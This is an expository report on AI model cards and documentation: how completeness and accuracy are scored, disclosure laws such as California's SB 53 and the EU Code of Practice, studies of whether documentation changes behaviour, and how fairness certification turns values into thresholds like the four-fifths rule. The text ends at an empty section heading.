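Mamirov and colleagues score documentation using software that searches the web for information about a model. Three language models then vote on whether the coverage of each topic is detailed, superficial or absent. Safety evaluation and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, make up 45% of the score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 altogether.

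xAI's models got about 80% by this method, compared with the company's 14 out of 100 on the index. Part of the explanation is probably that the two projects looked at different documents. The index scored Grok 3, for which xAI had disclosed none of the risk information the researchers wanted. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documentation for the later Grok 4.1, which concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. They also give these topics much more weight than the index does, and they don't ask about many of the business matters it covers, such as who uses the model. A buyer who sees only "80%" or "14 out of 100" cannot tell which questions the company answered.

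Automated scoring adds another source of error. Wan and colleagues also tried using an AI agent to supplement their own searches. For the average company, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators, but missed information that people had found on 8. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and often only an expert could tell. Mamirov and colleagues' three voters could all make the same mistake, and they judge how complete the documentation is, not whether it is correct.

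### When the entry is wrong or out of date

Researchers have studied the accuracy of documentation much less than its completeness, because measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answer. The available evidence on accuracy concerns licences, copied text, old cards and machine-generated cards.

A model card can state the correct licence and still mislead users about what they may do. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the top 500 in Chae and colleagues' study. Their cards give permissive open-source licences, usually Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use and modify a work. Alibaba has also published a usage policy with restrictions, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so someone relying on the card would assume there are none. Chae and colleagues doubt that Alibaba could enforce the restrictions, because users may never have seen the policy and the licence does not provide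 for such restrictions. Some of DeepSeek's smaller models come with the permissive MIT licence but are also subject to the licences of the models they were built from. The study describes these conflicts between documents but did not measure how often cards state the wrong licence.

Gao and colleagues found that many projects had similar passages on ethics, most of them identical word for word. Copying can be reasonable, since a model built on another may inherit its biases. But further training can change a model's behaviour, and a copied warning does not show that anyone has tested the new version. Some standard text is more useful, such as the carbon emissions results that some model-building tools track and add to the card automatically. These tools produced 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact that Liang and colleagues found.

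Mamirov and colleagues report that developers rarely update the documentation after major changes to a model, but did not measure how often this happens. The transparency index offers some indirect evidence. All 13 companies published a log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had not explained how they number and retire versions of their models. Their customers may have trouble telling whether a card describes the version they are using.

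Language models can draft model cards much faster than people can, and researchers have started to measure the errors. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 models from the models' scientific papers and technical files. They found no errors in 26 of the cards (54%). The other 22 had a median of one inaccurate section, usually because the cited source did not support the text or the language model had speculated.

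Error rates may be higher in ordinary use. The researchers started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and kept only those with existing English cards of at least 1,000 words, at most one per organisation. The quality of the drafts depended most on whether the model had a scientific paper, and many don't. The language model did better at the easier task of rearranging an existing card under standard headings, where the median card lost 4.5% of its facts and only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced text.

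Asking a language model for a more complete card can make the card less accurate. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could write model and dataset cards from scientific papers alone. They compared the results with reference cards produced from 2,541 sets of documents, each consisting of a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. They report a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source.

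AdaQE-CG, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built for their study of popularity, is designed to adapt text from the cards of similar models when it finds no information for a field. This may work for a description of a common architecture, but it is a poor way to fill in a section on bias or consent. The borrowed text raises the card's completeness score, and readers can no longer see from an empty field that the developer provided no information.

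### Duties to publish

Developers wrote most of these documents voluntarily, but some developers now have to publish them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the effective date for the main duties under both SB 53 and AB 2013, a Californian law requiring developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data.

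California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to publish a transparency report on their website by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A system card or model card with this information is enough.

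Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could meet all these requirements without disclosing how often the model makes mistakes or whether it treats women and men differently.

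SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own safety framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

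The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large developers, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, this requirement was removed to address opponents' concerns, and the revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million. Without the audits, the act does not require anyone outside the company to check a report before it is published.

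The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, separately from the technical files it requires for high-risk systems. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. The code includes a standard form for facts such as a model's size, training data, computing power and energy use. Developers who sign the code must keep the form up to date, but they don't have to publish it. Regulators can request it, and companies that build products on the model are entitled to parts of it. The act itself requires developers to publish a summary of the training data. A signatory's documentation could therefore be complete even though the public can read very little of it.

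Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the transparency index than other companies, mainly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code works, because the companies and researchers prepared the reports in May and June 2025, before the code was finished. Companies that were already more open may simply have been more willing to sign.

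### Late and missing reports

Even companies that normally publish reports have released models without them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the first version experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In the transparency index, OpenAI was one of the four companies credited with reporting risk results at release, but that credit was for a different model, o3. A company's score is therefore not a reliable guide to its other products.

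SB 53 might not prevent such cases. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company cannot avoid the duty just by calling a model something else. But of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they had used, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above the threshold. The act also exempts models that a developer shares primarily for development or evaluation. A company might argue that this covers an experimental release, but that argument would be weaker if the general public could use the model for everyday tasks.

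Wan and colleagues asked 23 developers to submit transparency reports for the 2025 index, and only seven did, half as many as in 2024. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The researchers list some of the reasons companies gave, without naming the companies. One did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to other businesses.

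## Whether documentation changes what people do

A model card can be complete and accurate and still make no difference, because nobody reads it or because its readers would have made the same choices anyway. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, analysed 37 proposed formats for AI documentation and 22 empirical studies of how people write and read it. They identify four routes by which documentation could improve how organisations build and use AI. The examples below apply them to the hiring software:

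| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Informing users | An employer reads that nobody has tested the software on applications for manual jobs, and doesn't use it for them |
| Aiding collaboration | The vendor's lawyers learn from the datasheet where the training data came from, and ask the engineers about consent |
| Prompting ethical reflection | An engineer filling in "ethical considerations" wonders whether the model penalises career breaks |
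| Improving development | A team that has to justify its choice of data in writing chooses more carefully |

Winecoff and Bogen found only limited evidence that documentation leads to better outcomes by any of these routes. Eight of the 37 formats they reviewed came with empirical evidence. For most of the others, researchers had shown only that someone could fill in the form, and Winecoff and Bogen put the original papers on model cards and datasheets in this group. Most of the empirical studies covered a single point in time, so they provide little evidence about whether habits last. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications by judgement instead of searching exhaustively, so they may have missed some evidence.

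On collaboration, the reviewed studies suggest that documents often start a conversation. Many AI practitioners skim the documentation and then arrange a meeting, and designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists directly. Documents have also helped teams discuss how to label gender in a dataset, and helped Wikipedia communities weigh trade-offs in model design. This works best within one organisation. A company that downloads somebody else's model usually can't meet the people who built it, so it has to rely on what they wrote.

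### Engineers with and without a datasheet

The most direct test of ethical reflection is Karen Boyd's doctoral research at the University of Maryland, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students a fictional job for a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat thieves and spot suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs, described as a sample of the available training data, and had about 25 minutes to plan what to do with them while thinking aloud.

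Boyd had built several problems into the task. About 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white, so the software might work badly for everyone else. The people in the photographs had not necessarily agreed to having them used. Predicting "suspicious behaviour" could mean punishing shoppers for things they had not done.

Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 randomly chosen participants. According to the datasheet, the website that supplied the photographs had mostly white and male users, and the people pictured might not have consented. After the session, Boyd interviewed everyone, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

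| When participants first raised an ethical problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without prompting | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

The result favours datasheets, but the sample was small. If datasheets had no effect, random assignment would still produce a gap at least as large as seven of 11 against four of 12 about one time in five. Boyd also decided which remarks counted as raising a problem, and knew who had a datasheet. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when engineers may have been thinking about racial bias more than usual.

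Every engineer without a datasheet named at least one problem by the end of the interview. The datasheet may therefore have affected when engineers spoke up more than whether they could recognise a problem. Boyd suggests that simply asking engineers about ethical issues during development could help a lot.

Some of the recordings show a datasheet changing someone's mind. One engineer joked through most of the document and dismissed entries as irrelevant to the job, until reaching a question about whether anyone had analysed the impact on the people pictured. The answer was no, and the engineer remarked, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Another was somewhat reassured that the datasheet existed at all, reasoning that somebody must already have raised the concerns about the data. That engineer still went on to read it critically, but a busier one might not have.

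Engineers who noticed a problem did not necessarily know how to solve it. Those who wanted a better balance of photographs disagreed about whether to match the shops' customers, match the US population, include equal numbers from each group, or aim for equal accuracy for each group. Two considered digitally darkening the skin of white people in the pictures. One, who had a datasheet, soon decided against it because facial features also differ, while the other, who had no datasheet, planned to automate the process.

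Winecoff and Bogen summarise Boyd's study as showing that practitioners struggled to develop concrete plans with or without documentation. Boyd is more cautious, because participants made too few unprompted decisions to compare the groups. All four who considered replacing the dataset had a datasheet, which might mean that the datasheet gave them the confidence to reject the data. But the interviewer's questions prompted many of the participants' proposals, and nobody had to carry one out.

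The experiment also tested an unusually candid datasheet. It described two of the problems, whereas many published documents leave the fields for such problems empty. An engineer who reads nothing about consent could easily conclude that it isn't a problem.

### What people leave out when they write

Model cards are also supposed to make their authors think. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) asked eight developers in Brazil to fill in a card for a system they might build to assess loan applicants or score university applicants. The developers thought aloud and then answered questions.

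Most of the developers' remarks about ethics were spoken and left off the cards. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the developers may have been selective about which issues they wrote down. Some of the difference is unsurprising, since people say more than they write and the interviewers asked about ethics. Even so, someone who read only the cards would have underestimated how much the developers had considered. The usual worry is the opposite, that developers write about ethics without thinking about it.

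The card's section on ethical considerations prompted more ethical discussion than any other section. This doesn't show that the card caused the reflection, because every participant also received a summary of four principles of medical ethics, and no group worked without a tool. The participants were also designing imaginary systems, so nothing they wrote could delay a product or embarrass an employer.

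A model card written after the model is finished comes too late to influence most decisions. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains each one, links to good examples and warns users about empty sections when they export the card. Users can also link a section to the code it describes.

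The researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had machine learning experience, half of whom worked without it. All of them learned about model cards beforehand and received a notebook with a poor model card. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, then about 20 more to build a new model and update the card.

| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
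|---|---|---|
| Added text on ethical considerations | 3 | 0 |
| Corrections to three planted errors, out of a possible 24 | 9 | 10 |

The DocML tool helped people keep their documents consistent. In the first task, six of the eight people without the tool changed the model card but left conflicting notes in the notebook, while six of the eight with the tool avoided this. DocML did not help people correct the card where it disagreed with the notebook about the software library, the model's settings and a description of the data, and nobody in either group fixed all three errors.

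The result on ethics is weaker than it looks. One of the three people who wrote about ethics could use DocML only at the end of the second task because of a technical fault. Two of the three entries recorded that the model used race and ethnicity, and the third discussed sensitive features and the model's effect on two groups of people. Such entries could help a buyer, but the study did not measure whether writing them led anyone to build a fairer model. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory study offers limited insight into how well prompts work in practice, especially because they had just reminded both groups about model cards.

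### Whether readers understand

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be useful to buyers and policymakers as well as to engineers. For *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) first showed ten experts in machine learning, language technology and ethics several kinds of model documentation. All ten doubted that an analyst without technical training would understand the standard card or know how to act on it. One complained that statements about possible bias were a "cop-out" because they gave no details.

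The researchers then designed an interactive card for a model that classifies the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative. Readers could type in their own sentences, compare results for different groups, and upload data. The card defined technical terms and warned readers when a group was too small for a reliable result. This could make a limitation easier to grasp. A hotel chain manager who doesn't know what "recall" means can still type in a typical guest complaint and see whether the model classifies it as negative.

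Twenty business analysts and others who used such models at work, but had no formal training in the field, tried both versions. Eighteen found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four complained of too much information.

These are opinions, not measurements of understanding. All participants saw the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model before seeing the interactive one. They may also have wanted to be polite about the researchers' design. The study did not test whether the interactive card led them to choose a better model or avoid a bad use. Winecoff and Bogen report that a significant proportion of the non-technical participants failed to identify even the model's basic purpose. They also quote a participant who would "lose patience after 30-40 seconds" of looking for information.

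The trade-off is that results are harder to compare when people test a model on their own examples. One of the experts argued that standard cards are valuable because everyone gets the same information. Two managers who test the hotel model on different complaints may reach opposite conclusions about it, and neither will have a result that a colleague can look up.

### The download experiment

Laboratory studies involve few people and artificial tasks, whereas Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on real users of Hugging Face. They already knew that models with cards accounted for most downloads, but this could mean that the developers of popular models are more likely to write cards. They therefore added cards to some models to test whether the cards themselves attract users.

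The researchers selected 42 fairly popular models that had either no card or a card of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for them, averaging nearly 600 words. The researchers uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the following week. For comparison, they randomly chose 92 models that met the same conditions and left them unchanged. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each upload, relative to each model's earlier average.

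A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because downloads across the whole site might rise or fall for other reasons. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the models with new cards:

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*P* + β₃*TP*

Here *Y* is a model's downloads, *T* is 1 if the model received a new card and 0 if it did not, and *P* is 1 after the upload and 0 before. Downloads change by β₂ in the comparison group and by β₂ + β₃ for models with new cards, so the difference, β₃, is the estimated effect of the card. If downloads rose by 10% with a new card and by 4% without, the estimate would be six percentage points. The estimate is right only if downloads in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new cards.

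Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%). Downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01). Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards made no detectable difference.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, because fewer people were looking for models. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, so it was also within the three weeks after the later upload. The small number of models could also explain the conflicting results, and the researchers call for larger randomised studies. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a detailed card can increase downloads, but not that it usually does.

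Even a clear increase in downloads would show only that more people adopted the models, not that they read about the limitations. A good card should sometimes reduce downloads. For example, a photo app's developer might read that the smile detector makes many mistakes with older men and choose a different model. Downloads would rise if the developer instead ignored the warning and downloaded the model because its installation instructions were clear.

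The cards also took about 40 minutes each to write. That may be enough time to collect existing information about a model, but hardly enough to test it on different groups of people and find problems nobody knew about.

### When disclosure is compulsory

Voluntary documentation mainly reaches people who look for it. The United States requires documentation for some predictive tools in health care. HTI-1, a federal rule published in January 2024, covers electronic health record software certified under a government programme. A developer that supplies a predictive tool with this software, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, must give users access to 31 "source attributes". These resemble the fields of a model card and include the tool's purpose, cautions about unsuitable uses, the data behind it, its measured performance and the steps its developer took to make it fair.

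The rule does more to ensure that fields are filled in than to ensure that anyone reads them. It requires developers to make the information available, but it does not require a doctor to open it before acting on a risk score, and a busy doctor has little reason to do so for every patient. The hospital staff who choose which tools to switch on are more likely to read the information, and it could be useful to them even if no doctor ever sees it.

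To measure the rule's effect, researchers would need to know whether these staff rejected or adjusted any tools because of what they read, and whether patients did better as a result. Counting the developers that had filled in all 31 attributes would not answer either question. The rule also took effect for all certified developers at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. In December 2025, the US health department proposed to remove the model-card requirements as part of a wider effort to deregulate health software. Removing them would allow another before-and-after comparison, but again with no obvious comparison group.

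Restaurant hygiene grades show how badly such comparisons can go wrong. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and attributed a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness to the grades. They also found that inspection scores had risen and that customers had become more sensitive to hygiene. For years, their study was a leading example of how publishing simple information can protect the public.

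In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the finding with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the grades came in, so illness in Los Angeles was bound to fall compared with the rest of the state once the outbreak ended. When they analysed neighbouring counties as if those counties had introduced grades at the same time, they found the same "effect", although none of them had changed its grading.

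The method was difference-in-differences, as in the download experiment, and the outbreak violated its central assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed alike. The reanalysis removes the best evidence that the grades prevented illness, though it does not prove that they had no benefit. The rise in inspection scores is a poor substitute for that evidence, because inspectors may become more generous when a grade affects a restaurant's income.

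A restaurant hygiene grade has advantages over a model card because an inspector assigns it, customers see it before they sit down, and a single letter needs no explanation. The claim that a long technical document written by the seller protects the public should therefore require stronger evidence than hygiene grades have provided.

### Why firms neglect documentation

Poor documentation is often a sensible response to how companies reward staff. Winecoff and Bogen found that engineers tend to see good documentation as less relevant to promotion than product work. Organisations typically prioritise it only when a regulation or client requires it. The people who benefit most from it usually work in another team or company, and they have no say in the writer's pay.

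Documentation takes time. In early trials of data statements, practitioners needed two to three hours to complete one, not counting the time spent gathering information. At that rate, a company with 500 datasets would need at least 1,000 hours. Engineers under pressure copy text from documents about other systems, leave questions blank, or record only what is useful to themselves. If they wait until the end of a project, they may forget why they made certain choices.

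Software can save some of this time by recording facts such as the size of a dataset or a model's settings. It cannot easily record why a team chose a particular group of people to label the data, or why the team accepted a known weakness. Those explanations matter most to someone assessing the risk of harm, and they are the most likely to go out of date if nobody has time to revise them.

People writing documentation can misjudge what to include even when they have enough time. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company and had them answer questions from the datasheet. The participants often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know. According to Winecoff and Bogen, some practitioners also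 misunderstand how bias can arise and wrongly state that bias is not relevant to their work.

Others know about a problem but prefer not to record it. They may feel unqualified to speculate about how customers will use a model, or not want personal responsibility for the answer. Winecoff and Bogen add that fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could plausibly discourage disclosure, but they cite no direct evidence. Such motives would help explain why, as Puhlfürß and colleagues found, developers write mostly about capability and reliability and overlook fairness, explainability and users' autonomy.

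An engineer who records a problem may have no power to fix it. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study of an organisation whose staff understood that social identities are complicated. The organisation still sorted people into fixed racial categories, and business demands largely determined what its documents said. Another documentation form would not have helped these employees, who already knew about the problem but lacked the authority to change the product.

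This suggests that companies should connect documents to decisions. For example, a blank field for test results by sex could automatically postpone the release of a hiring model until a named manager had reviewed it. Winecoff and Bogen note that structured fields make such triggers possible, but warn that these fields can oversimplify risks and draw attention away from anything not on the form.

### What a decisive study would measure

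The small sample is the easiest weakness to fix. If the true effect of a datasheet were as large as the gap in Boyd's results, a repeat of the experiment would need roughly 85 engineers, instead of 23, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller effect would require many more. But a larger version would still measure only what engineers say during a short exercise.

A better study would follow real decisions. Researchers could recruit several hundred employers who were about to buy hiring software, then randomly give half of them full model cards for the products on offer and the other half the usual sales material. Some products would be unsuitable for some employers, for instance because they worked badly on applications from older people, and the cards would disclose this.

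The researchers would then record whether each employer opened the card, understood the main limitation, bought a suitable product, and tested it on its own applications before relying on it. Several months later, they would compare how many qualified applicants each group of employers had wrongly rejected, by age and sex. They would measure each step because different failures need different remedies. If employers never open the card, a clearer explanation inside it will not help. Nor will better information help if they understand the card but buy the unsuitable product because it is cheaper.

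A second trial could test the effect on developers by randomly assigning product teams to write a card at the start of a project, at the end, or not at all. The main outcome would be changes to the product, such as new training data, a different cut-off score or a cancelled release. Independent testers would measure the error rates for each group. Both trials should include some cards with errors. If readers trust a false card as readily as a true one, better documentation habits could make a dishonest or careless developer's product easier to sell.

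## Turning an ethical value into a test with a pass mark

An employer who has no time to read a model card might prefer a certificate stating that the hiring software is fair. Before anyone can issue one, somebody has to turn "fair" into a measurable test with a pass mark. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) sets out a method for this called the VCIO model, short for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The group consisted of computer scientists, philosophers, engineers and social scientists, and was led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation.

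A value is a general concern, such as fairness. A criterion defines what fulfils or violates the value. Testers usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they look for an indicator, a sign they can monitor. The observable is the number or grade they record for that indicator.

The group borrows a lake example from one of its members, the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Everybody wants good water quality, but people who drink the water and people who fish in it have different criteria. Phosphate is an indicator for both, but the fish do better with more of it than is good for drinking water. Measuring phosphate more precisely would not settle how much there should be.

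### From fairness to a number

The steps might look like this for the hiring software. The last row adds a pass mark to the model's four levels, because a certificate also needs one.

| Step | Possible choice | Reasonable alternative | Who might choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness between women and men | Fairness to disabled applicants | Legislators, or the owner of a certification scheme |
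| Criterion | Women and men are equally likely to reach the shortlist | Suitable women and suitable men are equally likely to reach it | The scheme's committee, ideally with applicants |
| Indicator | Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's | Men's rate minus women's | The experts who write the test |
| Observable | The ratio for one employer's applications last year | The ratio for a set of invented applications | The tester and the vendor |
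| Threshold | At least 0.8 | At least 0.9 | A regulator or a buyer |

The AI Ethics Impact Group stresses that nobody can deduce a lower level from a higher one, so every step requires a new value judgement. Even a seemingly technical choice, such as testing on last year's applications, involves one, because if hardly anyone over 55 applied, the test will show almost nothing about how the software treats them. The group leaves regulators and users to decide what is acceptable, and wants everyone affected to help negotiate the requirements for each grade.

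*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) developed the model into a detailed specification for VDE, with grades from A to G. The project group included staff from Bosch, Siemens, SAP, BASF and several universities. VDE's rules did not require every affected group to take part.

None of the specification's seven indicators for fairness during development limits how differently a product may treat two groups. To get an A for its fairness metrics, a developer must use several throughout the product's life, develop them together with the people affected, and publish them. A vendor could get an A even if the published metrics showed that its software shortlisted women at half the rate of men. Hauschke and Hildebrandt deliberately leave minimum levels to buyers and governments, but an employer who sees an A for fairness will probably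 assume the results were good.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from 1978 US guidelines on employee selection. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They can object to a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant, or overlook a larger one if the numbers are small. The rule was therefore a guide for investigators. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), it has since become a general convention in fairness research, well beyond employment.

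Suppose 40 women and 40 men apply for a job, and the software shortlists 10 of the women and 12 of the men. The rates are 25% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 25/30, or 0.83, and the software passes. If it had shortlisted one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.75 and the software would have failed.

A confidence interval shows how little these 80 applications can establish. Statisticians usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error of the ratio is

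√(1/10 − 1/40 + 1/12 − 1/40) ≈ 0.365

Dividing and multiplying 0.83 by e^(1.96 × 0.365), which is about 2.05, gives a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.70. The result is compatible with software that shortlists women at less than half the rate of men or software that strongly favours women. If the rates stayed at 25% and 30%, the vendor would need about 12,300 applicants of each sex for the whole interval to be above 0.8.

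In a large sample, a gap can pass the four-fifths rule and still be statistically significant. With 4,000 women and 4,000 men, chance could not plausibly explain the difference between selection rates of 25% and 30%, but their ratio is 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold. American courts use both the four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance, and the two often give opposite results. A certifier has to decide in advance which one determines a pass.

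A vendor can get a larger sample by pooling different jobs, but the average may then hide what happens in some of them. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited recruitment at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, where staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and then choose a shortlist by hand. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a statistically significant difference. The shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job were less even:

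| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

The same recruitment process could pass or fail depending on which row the certifier used. The year matters too, because the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while both rates roughly halved. Candidates aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were missing from the data altogether, so a certifier could not calculate an impact ratio for them.

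Galdón-Clavell had no data on candidates' qualifications, so the audit does not prove discrimination. It also could not separate the platform's effect from that of the staff who chose the shortlists. A certificate for the platform alone would not have covered those staff.

### Two fairness measures that conflict

The impact ratio ignores who is suitable for the job. Other measures do take this into account, but they can contradict one another, as a dispute over software used in American courts showed. In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

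Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were correct and that one led to the other. The proof rests on an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
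- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software rated low risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the software rated high risk.

The equation comes from counting people. The software correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of the people who reoffend. For every correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

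Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each and base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the software misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in group A as in the other group.

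The developer can shift this gap from one measure to another but cannot remove it. Cutting group A's false positive rate to 5% while keeping PPV at 0.8 would mean missing 80% of its reoffenders. If the developer instead gave both groups a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%, a high-risk rating would be correct for 94% of the people who received it in group A and 80% in group B. PPV and both error rates can all match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the software never flags anyone wrongly. In the data on COMPAS, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

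The same arithmetic applies to hiring if p is the share of applicants who could do the job and a "flag" is a place on the shortlist. The software in the table would shortlist 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.4. That is far below four-fifths, even though the shortlist would be equally reliable for both groups and would miss the same share of suitable people in each.

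Even specialists can write a criterion that no useful product could meet. In one of the AI Ethics Impact Group's illustrative tables, the top grade for an indicator requires both equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups. If the proportion of suitable people differs between groups, software can meet both requirements only by shortlisting suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate, which makes it useless for selection. The AI Ethics Impact Group described its tables as work in progress.

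Conflicting fairness measures are easier to satisfy together if the test allows small differences. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that came close to satisfying several conflicting measures at once. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that coming close tends to get easier as models become more accurate.

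The tolerance a scheme needs depends on how much the groups' base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that the conflict remains even when the criteria only have to be met approximately. Suppose software gives each person a risk score from 0 to 1, and a scheme requires both groups to have the same average score. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, the scores must misstate the difference between the groups by 30 percentage points. If the base rates are 50% and 48%, the error is only two points, which a scheme could reasonably allow.

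Base rates can also change in response to the software, because people may train for a job if they think they have a fair chance of getting it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that, when behaviour responds this way, a decision rule can exist that makes both the error rates and the predictive value equal across groups. This is a reason not to treat today's base rates as permanent, but a certifier who tests a product on last year's applications has to use the base rates in that data.

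A certificate of "fairness" is therefore uninformative unless it specifies:

- which groups the tester compared
- what counted as a suitable applicant, and who judged it
- which rates had to be similar, and which could differ
- the limit, and how the tester allowed for chance
- the version of the software, the cut-off score, the kinds of job and the period.

### Certifying a failure rate

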